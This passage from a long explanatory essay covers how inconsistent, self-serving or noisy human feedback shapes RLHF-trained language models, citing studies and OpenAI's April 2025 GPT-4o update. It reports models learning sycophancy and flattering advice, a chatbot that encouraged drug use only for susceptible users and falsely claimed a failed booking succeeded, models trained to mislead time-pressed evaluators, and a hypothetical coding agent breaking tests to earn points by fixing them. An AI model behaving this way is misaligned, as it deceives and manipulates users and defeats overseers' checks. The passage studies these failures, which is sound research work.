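Shah and colleagues fix this in a variant called E-COACH, which multiplies the update at step t by γᵗ. They prove that it converges under all three kinds of feedback, though not necessarily to the best policy. They say in their abstract that the original COACH can also go wrong when feedback is an advantage, but in their detailed analysis they say it should converge in that case. The proofs assume a consistent trainer, so they don't cover people who contradict themselves.

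Even a consistent trainer doesn't say which kind of feedback she is giving. The dog trainers in Ho and colleagues' first experiment received the same instructions but still split into two main groups that used praise to mean different things.

### Do people teach language models this way?

It is plausible that people praise a chatbot less as they come to expect good answers from it, but the dog and robot experiments aren't direct evidence of this. Ho and colleagues note that they didn't test learners presented as AI. The mathematics is easier to apply to chatbots because it shows what would follow if people did behave this way.

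Standard RLHF resembles TAMER in one important respect, since it fits a model to human judgements and then favours whatever that model scores highly. Arumugam and colleagues describe a 2017 method by Christiano and colleagues for learning from preference comparisons, a forerunner of RLHF, as inspired by TAMER. But comparisons offer some protection that separate scores don't. If a rater judges outputs A and B relative to what she expects of the model, the difference between her judgements is

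(Q_A − V) − (Q_B − V) = Q_A − Q_B

When the manager compares two summaries side by side, her expectations, V, cancel, just as the Z term does in DPO. She should still pick the better summary, even if she has become harder to please.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can change as users come to expect better answers. Suppose users give a thumbs up to any answer that beats their expectations. An answer worth 0.5 gets a thumbs up from people used to answers worth 0.2, and a thumbs down a year later from people used to answers worth 0.9. A developer who pools the two years of ratings would find opposite labels on equally good answers and might blame careless users. The share of thumbs up would also be a poor measure of progress, because it could stay flat while the model improved.

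How strongly this affects real ratings depends partly on how well people know the model's usual behaviour. The dog trainers saw every move, and their estimates of a dog's ability correlated at about 0.95 with its true ability. A paid rater may judge outputs from several models without knowing which is which, and an occasional user sees very little of what a model does. Someone who corrects the same assistant every week and sees its saved notes take effect is much more like the dog trainers. Users may also not be trying to teach the model. A thumbs down can be a way to vent, and an objection in chat is often just an attempt to get a better answer.

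The risk of reward cycles depends on how the developer assigns rewards. In the form of RLHF described earlier, the model gives one answer and receives one score, so it has no earlier step to repeat. An agent that works through many steps could fall into a reward cycle if its developer added up the praise for each step. For example, a coding agent that earned a point whenever a failing test passed could earn more points by breaking the test and fixing it again. Scoring only the finished work would remove that incentive, but it would also discard users' feedback on the steps along the way.

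## When do corrections serve the person who gives them?

A correction can be sincere and consistent and still mainly serve the person who gives it. That person may want a pleasant answer, to finish giving feedback with as little effort as possible, or to pull a shared model towards her own taste. The manager might give a thumbs up to a summary because it flatters her team, or click on the first of two versions because she is late for a meeting. If her company asks every manager to rate its shared assistant, she might exaggerate her dislike of long summaries so that her ratings outweigh those of colleagues who prefer detail.

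Corrections that serve the person who gives them often do no harm. A personal assistant should suit its user, so if a manager likes a cheerful tone in notes that only she reads, a system that learns this is working as it should. Problems arise when a developer pools her feedback with other people's, or when the change she wants hurts someone else, such as a boss who never hears about a missed deadline. Her feedback can also conflict with her own later judgement, if she comes to wish the assistant had told her something less pleasant.

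### Do raters reward agreement?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a bias towards agreement in 15,000 preference comparisons from an Anthropic dataset. They had GPT-4 compare each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which one was more truthful or more assertive, then used the features to predict the raters' choices. A match with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

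Training can magnify even a six-point difference. Suppose raters choose an answer that agrees with a user's false belief over one that corrects it 56% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the agreeing answer scores 0.24 points higher. Optimising the penalised objective in RLHF multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(r/β), where r is the score gap and β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 11. A model that agreed with the false belief 20% of the time before training would do so about 74% of the time afterwards. If raters had preferred the correction by the same margin, the share would fall to about 2%.

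Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the general rule. In the notation used here, the change in the share of agreeing answers is

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the share before training, m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing answers, m₀ is the same average over the correcting answers, and Z is the average over all answers. Training increases sycophancy on a question exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero for a model that almost never agrees with the false belief, so a model that is sure of its facts has little sycophancy to amplify.

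The reward can favour correction on average even when raters favour agreement in most comparisons. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and 5% of the time in the tenth, where it is obviously absurd. Each of the nine pairs adds 0.2 points to the reward for agreeing, but the tenth subtracts 2.9, so the total is −1.1.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement. They wrote prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer or doubts a right one, had a language model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored the answers with the reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then generated several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured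 agreement and fell on the others.

These reward models favoured correction on most of the prompts, which may help explain why Sharma and colleagues got mixed results when they optimised answers with the reward model for Claude 2. When they used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an older model, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often, but the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2 made the model repeat them more often. The model was already somewhat sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so preference training can't be the only cause of sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that models rarely dropped a correct answer when a user objected before any fine-tuning, but every fine-tuned version dropped correct answers. Fine-tuning includes imitation of written answers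 as well as preference training.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because someone with a misconception is likely to prefer an answer that repeats it. If they are right, thumbs-up ratings from users are riskier than comparisons by paid raters who judge answers to other people's questions.

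Using independent raters doesn't remove the problem, though. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and asked crowd workers to choose between a persuasive, sycophantic answer that endorsed the misconception and a helpful one that corrected it. The workers couldn't look anything up. They usually chose the truthful answer, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. They weren't the users who held the belief and had nothing to protect in the conversation, so some of them were probably persuaded. The test was severe, because the researchers had picked each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts for its high score.

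### How people rate flattering advice

We can check whether a model was right to agree with a factual claim, but we seldom can with personal advice. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied models that endorse users' actions rather than their beliefs. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The community had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

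Two experiments tested how people respond to such advice. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read an AI answer that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds.

| Effect of the flattering AI, compared with the critical one | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
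|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +13% | +13% |

Participants rated the flattering answers about half a point higher in quality on a seven-point scale. The difference is modest, but a developer who trains on such ratings would be rewarding answers that made people less willing to repair a relationship. Participants described the flattering AI as objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one, so many of them don't seem to have recognised the flattery.

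The comparison probably overstates how much people like flattery itself. In the live experiment, the researchers told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People may have preferred the flattering chatbot because the other was so harsh, and they might have liked a balanced adviser best. Nobody had established who was at fault in these real conflicts, so the critical chatbot was presumably unfair to some participants and may have deserved their lower ratings. The experiment with imagined disputes is less affected by this second problem because it used cases with a community verdict.

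The participants also gave their ratings straight after reading or chatting, so we don't know whether they would have stood by them a month later. Cheng and colleagues (2026) have since published an expanded version in *Science*, with three experiments and 2,405 people, and again found that a single conversation made people less willing to take responsibility.

*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers measure sycophancy and criticizes them for not evaluating how humans perceive it. That perception matters for training because a user who can see that a model is flattering her might rate it lower.

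### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into these problems in a product with hundreds of millions of users. On Thursday, April 24, 2025, it began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

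OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On May 2, its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a more complicated explanation. The GPT-4o update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

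One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal generally useful, since a thumbs down usually means something went wrong, but acknowledges that it can favour agreeable answers. The company also believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

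A made-up example shows how adding a useful signal can reverse what a model learns. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores it two points below. With weights of 80% and 20%, the honest answer's combined score is higher by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. With weights of 60% and 40%, it is lower by 0.2 points. A developer who tested each signal separately would see no change, because only the weights are different.

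OpenAI tested the combined model before release. Its automated evaluations generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give a new version to a small group of users and compare their behaviour with everyone else's, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought that the model "felt" slightly off, though they mostly worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the update because of the favourable results, despite the testers' unease.

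The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching this fault because they measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, all of which flattery can improve. If users' approval has helped train a model, their approval is weak evidence that the training went well. The testers' vague discomfort was more informative because it didn't depend on whether they enjoyed the conversation.

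OpenAI didn't publish a comparison that removed one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs signal contributed. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B results are good.

### What if only a few users reward bad behaviour?

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a small group with bad judgement can have more than a little influence on a model trained on everyone's feedback when the model can tell users apart. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, and repeated the cycle of conversation, rating and retraining several times.

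In one scenario, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Some users approved when the chatbot encouraged them, while the others approved of sound advice. Even when only 2% of users approved of encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage them and to behave properly with the rest.

The best-scoring policy was to read the background information about each user and respond accordingly, because encouraging everyone would have annoyed 98% of users and giving everyone sound advice would have lost the approval of the other 2%. This makes the fault hard to find. A reviewer who reads 50 conversations at random has a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

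When a booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to say that it had booked the ticket, because users couldn't see the error and rated the good news highly. This harmful behaviour had nothing to do with what users wanted to hear about themselves, and their feedback was reasonable given what they knew.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, with limited success. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, this filtering stopped the lies, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of travelling, for instance by raising doubts about the weather.

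The main weakness of this research is that language models played all the users. The researchers wrote the susceptible users' backgrounds to suggest that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. They report that the result doesn't depend on the exact wording, but real users' weaknesses may be much harder to infer from a conversation. The experiments show that a model can learn to identify and exploit a small group of users if their conversations contain such clues, but they don't measure how often real conversations do. Paid raters are harder to exploit individually, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

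### Approval without correctness

Raters can also approve of wrong answers because they don't have time to check them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write short programs. People then had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct and ten minutes to judge each program. For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar answers and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena.

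| Task | Change in approval after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators' approval rose in every setting after RLHF, but correctness hardly improved. Before RLHF, answers to questions often contained arguments for both sides or nonsensical evidence. Afterwards, they contained consistent arguments and invented statistics, which the evaluators found much more convincing.

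This looked like strong evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people until *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the code. The software had cut the stories so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answer in about 86–88% of cases. The reward models hadn't seen the stories at all, so they couldn't recognise a right answer, and training could reward little except a persuasive style.

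Chandna and colleagues re-ran the version with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they put the shortened stories back and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose.

They didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain a model on the other two settings. The software had also cut off about a third of the programming problems, a less severe fault, so the programming result may hold up better. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate. It does resemble the position of a rater who has three minutes to judge a long document, but the original paper presented the set-up as standard practice. Its results are better read as a warning about tasks that neither the model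 nor the grader can check than as an estimate of what RLHF usually does.

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. But they doubt that the paper shows how much effect the incentive has with paid raters, and they point out that the known failure in a real product came from users' feedback.

### Saving effort

A rater who wants to finish quickly isn't particularly trying to change the model. She might always pick the longer answer, accept the form's suggested answers, or leave a slider in the middle. Unlike fatigue, this can start with the first item.

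The way developers pay raters can encourage self-serving corrections. Wen and colleagues paid $3 for a correct judgement about a story question and $1.50 for an incorrect one. Before RLHF, evaluators who used the full three minutes were right 57–59% of the time, which earned them about $2.37 per question, compared with $2.25 for tossing a coin. They read carefully for about 12 cents more per question, so money evidently wasn't their only motive. The researchers had also checked their skills beforehand. A developer who pays a flat fee and checks nothing would give raters no financial reason to read the story.

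For the programs, the payments depended on how confident the evaluator was:

| Judgement | Stated confidence | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | $9 |
| Correct | 75% | $4 |
| Unsure | 50% | $2 |
| Incorrect | 75% | $2 |
| Incorrect | 100% | $1 |

Someone who is 60% sure can expect $5.80 if she claims to be certain and $3.20 if she claims 75% confidence. Exaggerating always raises the expected payment, even for someone who is barely better than guessing. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the payments to discourage people from answering "unsure", and that the confidence figures aren't true probabilities.

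Shortcuts do more damage than random clicking because different raters tend to take the same ones. Suppose 70% of raters are careful and choose the better of two answers 80% of the time, while the other 30% try to save effort. If those 30% toss coins, the group chooses the better answer 71% of the time, regardless of its length. If they always pick the longer answer, the group chooses the better answer 86% of the time when it is longer but only 56% when it is shorter. A reward model trained on these choices will learn to give longer answers higher scores.

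A model can then be trained to exploit the shortcut. In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues noticed that evaluators usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they trained the model by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests. Many of the trained model's faulty programs later passed every test the evaluators wrote for them, even though the evaluators spent slightly longer on its programs than on the earlier ones (558 seconds, against 540).

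A rater can now save almost all of the effort by pasting the task into a language model and copying its verdict. Developers may struggle to measure how common this is, because a copied label looks the same as any other. Agreement between raters, the usual check, can rise even as the labels become less accurate. If five raters judge an item independently and each is right 80% of the time, any two of them agree 68% of the time, and the majority is right 94% of the time. If three of the five secretly use the same language model, which is also right 80% of the time, average agreement rises to 78%. But the three copies always form a majority, so the majority is right only 80% of the time.

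The language model might be a better judge than a hurried rater, and many developers deliberately use AI judges. The harm comes when a developer doesn't know that raters have used one. She may think she has five human opinions when three of them come from the same model and share its biases and blind spots, and she may use them to check a model of the same family. She could look for a preference for the second answer, since language models acting as judges tend to favour it more than people do. But this could only help her assess a large batch of labels, not a single rater's choice.

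### Steering a shared model

Strategic misreporting takes more thought than flattery or haste. Suppose five raters rate how blunt a shared model should be from 0 to 10, and their ideal scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. If they all report honestly and the developer takes the mean, the model gets a 5. If the last rater reports 10 instead of 8, the mean rises to 5.4, which is closer to the 8 she wants.

The median, the middle report, stays at 5. She can change it only by reporting a number below 5, which would make the model less blunt. So she does best to report honestly, whatever the others do.

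When the developer uses the mean, the other raters are also tempted to exaggerate. If the raters who want 2 and 4 report 0, and those who want 6 and 8 report 10, the mean goes back to 5. The exaggerations happen to cancel out here, but the developer would now think her raters were bitterly divided.

A drawback of the median is that it ignores how far people are from the middle. With ideals of 5, 5, 5, 10 and 10, the median is 5 and the mean is 7, so the last two raters have no influence on the median.

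Raters who compare pairs of outputs can't report a 10, but they can exaggerate by being too consistent. Suppose the manager slightly prefers short summaries, by one point on the Bradley–Terry scale. If she answers honestly, she will pick the short one 73% of the time. If she picks it every time, a model trained on her choices will learn a much stronger preference. Her retest agreement will also rise from 61% to 100%, so a developer who gives more weight to consistent raters would reward her for misreporting.

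### What does it cost to make honesty the best policy?

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, extend this reasoning from a single score to RLHF. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can do better by misreporting, whatever the other raters do. In their model, each rater cares about d features of the output, such as length and bluntness, and has a weight for each:

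rᵢ = θᵢ · φ

Here φ is the list of features, θᵢ is rater i's list of weights, and rᵢ is how much she likes the output. The developer wants the policy with the highest average rating across all k raters.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that two recent methods for combining different people's preferences aren't strategyproof, meaning that a rater can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. One of their examples has two raters and two possible outputs, which differ in two features. Rater 1 cares only about the first feature and rater 2 only about the second. Output A has half a unit of each feature, and output B has three quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second.

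| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1, honest | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Rater 2, honest | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average of honest reports | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Rater 1, pretending to dislike the second feature | 0 | 0.75 |
| Average after the lie | 0.25 | 0.375 |

If the raters report honestly, the developer picks A. If rater 1 pretends to dislike the second feature, which she doesn't care about, the developer picks B. Rater 1 gains a quarter of a unit, rater 2 loses half a unit, and the true average falls. In the worst case, a single strategic rater can make the resulting model almost arbitrarily bad.

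Their main theorem shows that, without further assumptions, no strategyproof method can avoid a large loss. In the worst case, with k raters, it achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average, so with five raters it could lose 80% of the benefit, and more data doesn't help. The proof turns RLHF into a voting problem and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which states that a voting rule nobody can manipulate must either always follow the same voter or only ever choose between the same two options. The first kind of rule does badly when everyone else wants the opposite, and the second does badly when nobody likes either option.

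The median rule escapes in the bluntness example because the preferences have a special shape. There is one scale, and each rater likes an outcome less the further it is from her ideal. Kleine Buening and colleagues get something similar with several features by assuming that the developer can adjust each feature independently of the others. Their method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, then works as follows:

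1. Estimate each rater's weights separately from her own comparisons, by maximum likelihood (the MLE in the name).
2. Draw a margin of error around each estimate.
3. Take the median weight for each feature, for every combination of weights within those margins.
4. Judge each possible policy by the combination that makes it look worst, and choose the policy that does best on this test.

The result is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimates can shift the median and leave a little room for manipulation. With high probability, a rater's gain from misreporting is at most

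C · κ · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

where n is the number of comparisons per rater, δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and C is a constant. κ is larger when her comparisons tell the developer less about the policies it might choose. Four times as many comparisons would roughly halve the limit on what she could gain.

The developer's own loss, compared with the best policy, has two parts. The first comes from using the median instead of the mean and is proportional to √(d/k), so it shrinks as the number of raters (k) rises. The second comes from estimation errors and is proportional to k√(d/n), so it grows with more raters unless each also makes more comparisons (n). Ignoring logarithms, a developer who doubles the number of raters needs four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total, to keep the second part from growing. The extra factor of k remains in the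 guarantee even if all the raters want the same thing and have no reason to lie.

The assumptions are hard to meet for language models. The features of a text are hard to adjust independently, since adding warnings to an answer also makes it longer. The method also requires a known list of features and preferences that are a weighted sum of them. It needs enough labels from each person to estimate that person's weights, but many datasets have only a few labels per rater. Others have proposed paying raters in a way that makes honesty profitable, which Kleine Buening and colleagues consider impractical in many real applications.

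Taking the median also does not correct for sincere self-interest. If three of five raters honestly enjoy flattery, the median rater does too, and a strategyproof method will still favor flattery. Cheng and colleagues' participants weren't trying to manipulate anyone when they gave the flattering chatbot higher ratings.

Public feedback systems are easier to manipulate than a panel of hired raters, because anyone may be able to take part and the operator often doesn't know who they are. A company could want its own model to rank higher, and a political group could want a popular chatbot to favour its views. Using the median protects against one person who exaggerates, but that person can still shift it by opening several accounts. If the rater who wanted a blunt model added two accounts that both reported 10, the reports would be 2, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10 and 10, and the median would rise from 5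 to 6.

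## What does unreliable feedback do to a fine-tuned model?

Random mistakes in feedback mostly weaken what a model learns, and training can still work with a surprising number of them. Mistakes that follow a pattern can teach the model the wrong thing, and more data with the same pattern then only reinforces the error.

### The effect of random flips

Suppose a rater would choose A over B with probability p, and the flip rate is ε. A label in favour of A can arise in two ways. Either she means A and no flip occurs, or she means B and a flip does:

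p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = (1 − 2ε)p + ε

With p = 0.9 and ε = 0.15, roughly the flip rate that would explain 75% retest agreement, the observed preference p′ is 0.78.

Subtracting a half from both sides shows what survives:

p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

As long as ε is below 50%, the two sides have the same sign, so A is still preferred. But the preference is weaker, so the Bradley–Terry model fits a smaller score gap. In the example, the gap falls from log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 to log(0.78/0.22) = 1.27.

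When a fraction ε of labels is flipped at random, the developer also needs more data to detect which response people prefer. The flips multiply the margin between the two responses by 1 − 2ε. If the preference is close to even, they hardly change the random variation in each label. The error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so the developer needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels to detect the smaller margin.

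| Flip rate | A 90% preference becomes | Fitted score gap | Labels needed for a near-even pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 1× |
| 15% | 78% | 1.27 | 2× |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 6× |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 25× |
| 45% | 54% | 0.16 | 100× |

The multiple is higher for pairs with a clear preference, but those pairs need few labels anyway. At p = 0.9 and a 15% flip rate, a majority of five labels is right 93% of the time, compared with 90% for a single label without flips.

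Flips also shrink large gaps more than small ones. At a 15% flip rate, even a unanimous preference looks like 85% agreement, so the fitted gap between two directly compared answers can't exceed 1.73. This can put two answers in the wrong order if nobody compares them directly. Suppose A is five points better than C, B is four points better than C, and D is halfway between B and C. Raters compare A with C, B with D, and D with C. The flips shrink A's lead over C from 5 to 1.7. They also shrink each two-point step between B and C to 1.19, so B's lead over C becomes 2.4 and B ranks above A. More labels on the same three pairs would not fix this, but comparing A with B would.

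### Why a smaller gap isn't harm in itself

RLHF multiplies the odds of an answer by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β is the penalty, so shrinking every score gap by 30% has the same effect as raising β by 43%. The model changes in the right direction but less than it should, and a developer who notices can lower β to compensate.

Some ways of using a reward model ignore the size of the gaps between scores. Best-of-N selection keeps the highest-scoring of N answers, so halving every score doesn't change which answer it keeps. If a reward model trained on flipped labels picks worse answers in a best-of-N test, it must be ranking some answers in the wrong order.

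### Swapping labels on purpose

After the choice-blindness experiment, Wu measured how much label corruption a reward model can tolerate. Wu took about 161,000 preference comparisons from an Anthropic dataset, randomly swapped the labels on 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them, and trained two kinds of reward model, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), on the results. Wu then tested the models on 8,552 pairs with the original labels.

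Wu estimates that the average score gap halved for DeBERTa when 16.3% of labels were swapped, and for Gemma when 32.6% were. The formula predicts that the gap will shrink, and that it will halve by a swap rate of 25% at the latest, because 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 and large gaps shrink faster. The formula alone therefore can't explain Gemma's higher figure. The difference may be because Wu trained the model for a single pass through the data, or because of how Wu estimated the halving point, since Wu tested no swap rates between 30% and 50%.

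Accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were corrupted, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%. It reached chance only at 50%, where the labels carry no information. Wu sees this as a danger because a developer who checks only accuracy wouldn't notice that a tenth of the labels were wrong.

A stable accuracy figure means that most pairs are still in the right order, but it doesn't show some of the damage. At 10% corruption, DeBERTa lost only 0.9 points of accuracy but changed its verdict on 11% of the test pairs. This implies that it switched from right to wrong on about 6% of pairs and from wrong to right on about 5%. Some of those switches would have happened anyway, because two training runs on identical data don't produce identical models.

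The test labels are unreliable too. Wu notes that researchers and raters agreed on only about 63% of comparisons in this dataset, and puts its existing noise at 10–15%. That estimate looks low. If two people intend the same answers and have the same flip rate, 63% agreement implies a rate of about 25%. At that rate, only about half of any real loss of accuracy would show up in the test score. Wu's swaps also come on top of this noise, so a swap rate of 16.3% would mean a total flip rate of about 33%.

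The best-of-N test was a better measure of harm. Wu had another model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, then used each corrupted reward model to pick the best answer to each prompt. A reward model trained on the original labels scored the picks. The uncorrupted reward model's picks scored 0.335 points higher than a random answer. This gain shrank as corruption rose and was effectively zero at 50% corruption.

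The judge was the uncorrupted reward model, so this test probably overstates the gain without corruption, where the same model both picked the answers and scored them. Wu also warns that the scores from every corrupted reward model rose as the number of answers grew, even when the model was trained on pure noise. The highest of 64 numbers is almost always larger than the highest of two, whatever the numbers mean. A reward model's own rising scores are therefore not evidence of improvement, with or without corrupted labels.

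More worryingly, as swapped labels weakened the quality signal, DeBERTa's scores became more correlated with answer length. The correlation was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. At 50%, the rank correlation was 0.39. A reward model that has learned nothing about quality can still give scores that aren't random, and optimising against this one would have favoured longer answers.

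### Which labels are wrong

Wu also swapped 30% of the labels selectively, choosing the pairs with the smallest score gaps in one version and the largest in the other. Swapping the close pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both reward models, while swapping the clear ones left it largely intact. DeBERTa ranked 40% of test pairs differently after the close pairs were swapped, and 23% after the clear ones were. Since people are most likely to waver on close pairs, Wu concludes that random swaps understate the harm of real inconsistency.

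This result is hard to reconcile with the formula. If raters split 55 to 45 on a pair, swapping every label makes the split 45 to 55, a small change. Swapping the labels on a pair they split 90 to 10 makes it 10 to 90, which should do far more damage. Perhaps the pairs that the reward model scored similarly weren't close for the raters, and swapping their labels reversed subtle distinctions that people were sure about. Before developers rely on this result, someone should repeat the experiment with pairs sorted by how the raters split.

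Even if the result holds up, wavering is milder than what Wu simulated. A rater who wavers on a close pair picks the worse answer at most half the time, so her labels provide little information, whereas Wu reversed all the labels for those pairs.

### From noisy labels to a trained model

Wu didn't use the corrupted reward models to train a language model. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) used DPO to fine-tune T5-Large, a language model with 770 million parameters, on noisy preferences for two tasks: summarising Reddit posts and answering users' questions helpfully.

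They needed to know the right answer to every comparison, so they trained a much larger model, with 11 billion parameters, on human preferences and treated its scores as the truth. They then simulated raters who made three kinds of error:

- Random noise flips every label with the same probability.
- Stochastic noise follows the Bradley–Terry model, with a setting that makes all choices more or less random.
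- Gaussian noise adds a random amount to each answer's score before the comparison, as if the rater had misjudged its quality.

The measure of success was the win rate, the share of test prompts on which the large model scored the fine-tuned model's answer above the starting model's.

When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, raising that share by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong, with a win rate above one half, but at 50% the fine-tuned model was worse than the original model.

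A simplified calculation reproduces the shape of this curve. Suppose half of the starting model's answers are good and half are bad, raters prefer a good one 90% of the time, and β is 0.5, as in the experiment. With perfect estimates, the trained model's odds of a good answer are (p′/(1 − p′))², where p′ is the share of labels that favor the good answer after flips. If we count ties as half a win, its win rate against the starting model is 74% with no flips, 71% at a 15% flip rate, 65% at 30%, 58% at 40% and 50% at 50%. The win rate falls slowly at first because the model trained without flips gives good answers nearly all the time, and a slightly weaker training signal changes few of them.

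The real decline at the end was steeper, probably because of error in the estimates. At 45%, each label near an even split carries about a hundredth as much information as a clean one, so chance patterns can be as strong as the real signal. That would also explain why training on coin tosses made the model worse instead of leaving it unchanged. Perfect estimates from coin tosses would show no preference, but a finite set of random labels contains accidental patterns that the model can learn.

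Gao and colleagues also tried to limit the damage by raising β, which holds the model closer to its starting point. This generally didn't help and in some cases did harm. That fits the formula, because flips already weaken the push from each preference, and a higher β weakens it further.

### Why the results differ

The two experiments' results differ partly because they used different measures. Accuracy and best-of-N selection depend only on the order of the scores. Win rate after DPO also depends on their size, because a smaller gap between scores changes the model less. Some of the drop in win rate that Gao and colleagues found might therefore disappear if the developer chose a lower β for noisier data.

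Wu and Gao's team also counted noise from different starting points. Wu swapped labels in human data that was already unreliable. Gao and colleagues started with simulated raters who always chose the answer with the higher score, and counted any other choice as noise. By that definition, a rater who followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly would have a noise rate of about 21% on the summaries and 29% on the conversations, judging by the settings they used for stochastic noise. A 30% noise rate in their experiments is therefore much less alarming than 30% of labels flipped in a real dataset.

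Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between the three kinds of noise at the same rate. This seems compatible with Wu's result on close pairs, because Wu reversed an entire category of labels, which made the error systematic. Stochastic and Gaussian noise also fall mostly on close pairs, but neither causes the worse answer to be chosen more often than the better one, so the better answer is still preferred overall given enough labels.

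Gao and colleagues cite an estimate that 19–37% of crowd workers' preferences disagree with a reference such as an expert's choice. This includes genuine differences of opinion, so it isn't a flip rate. If it were, most datasets would fall in the range where training still works fairly well, and the worst would be close to the steep part of the curve.

Neither experiment trained a model with more than 2 billion parameters on noisy labels, and Wu says production reward models typically have 7 to 70 billion or more. Gemma tolerated more corruption than DeBERTa, so larger models may tolerate even more. Wu also cites a 2024 study by Shen and colleagues in which reward models seemed robust when fewer than 30–40% of labels were randomly flipped. But two models of different designs are too few to establish a trend, and Wu notes that a larger model may learn subtler shortcuts that hide the damage.

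### When the missing information is the context

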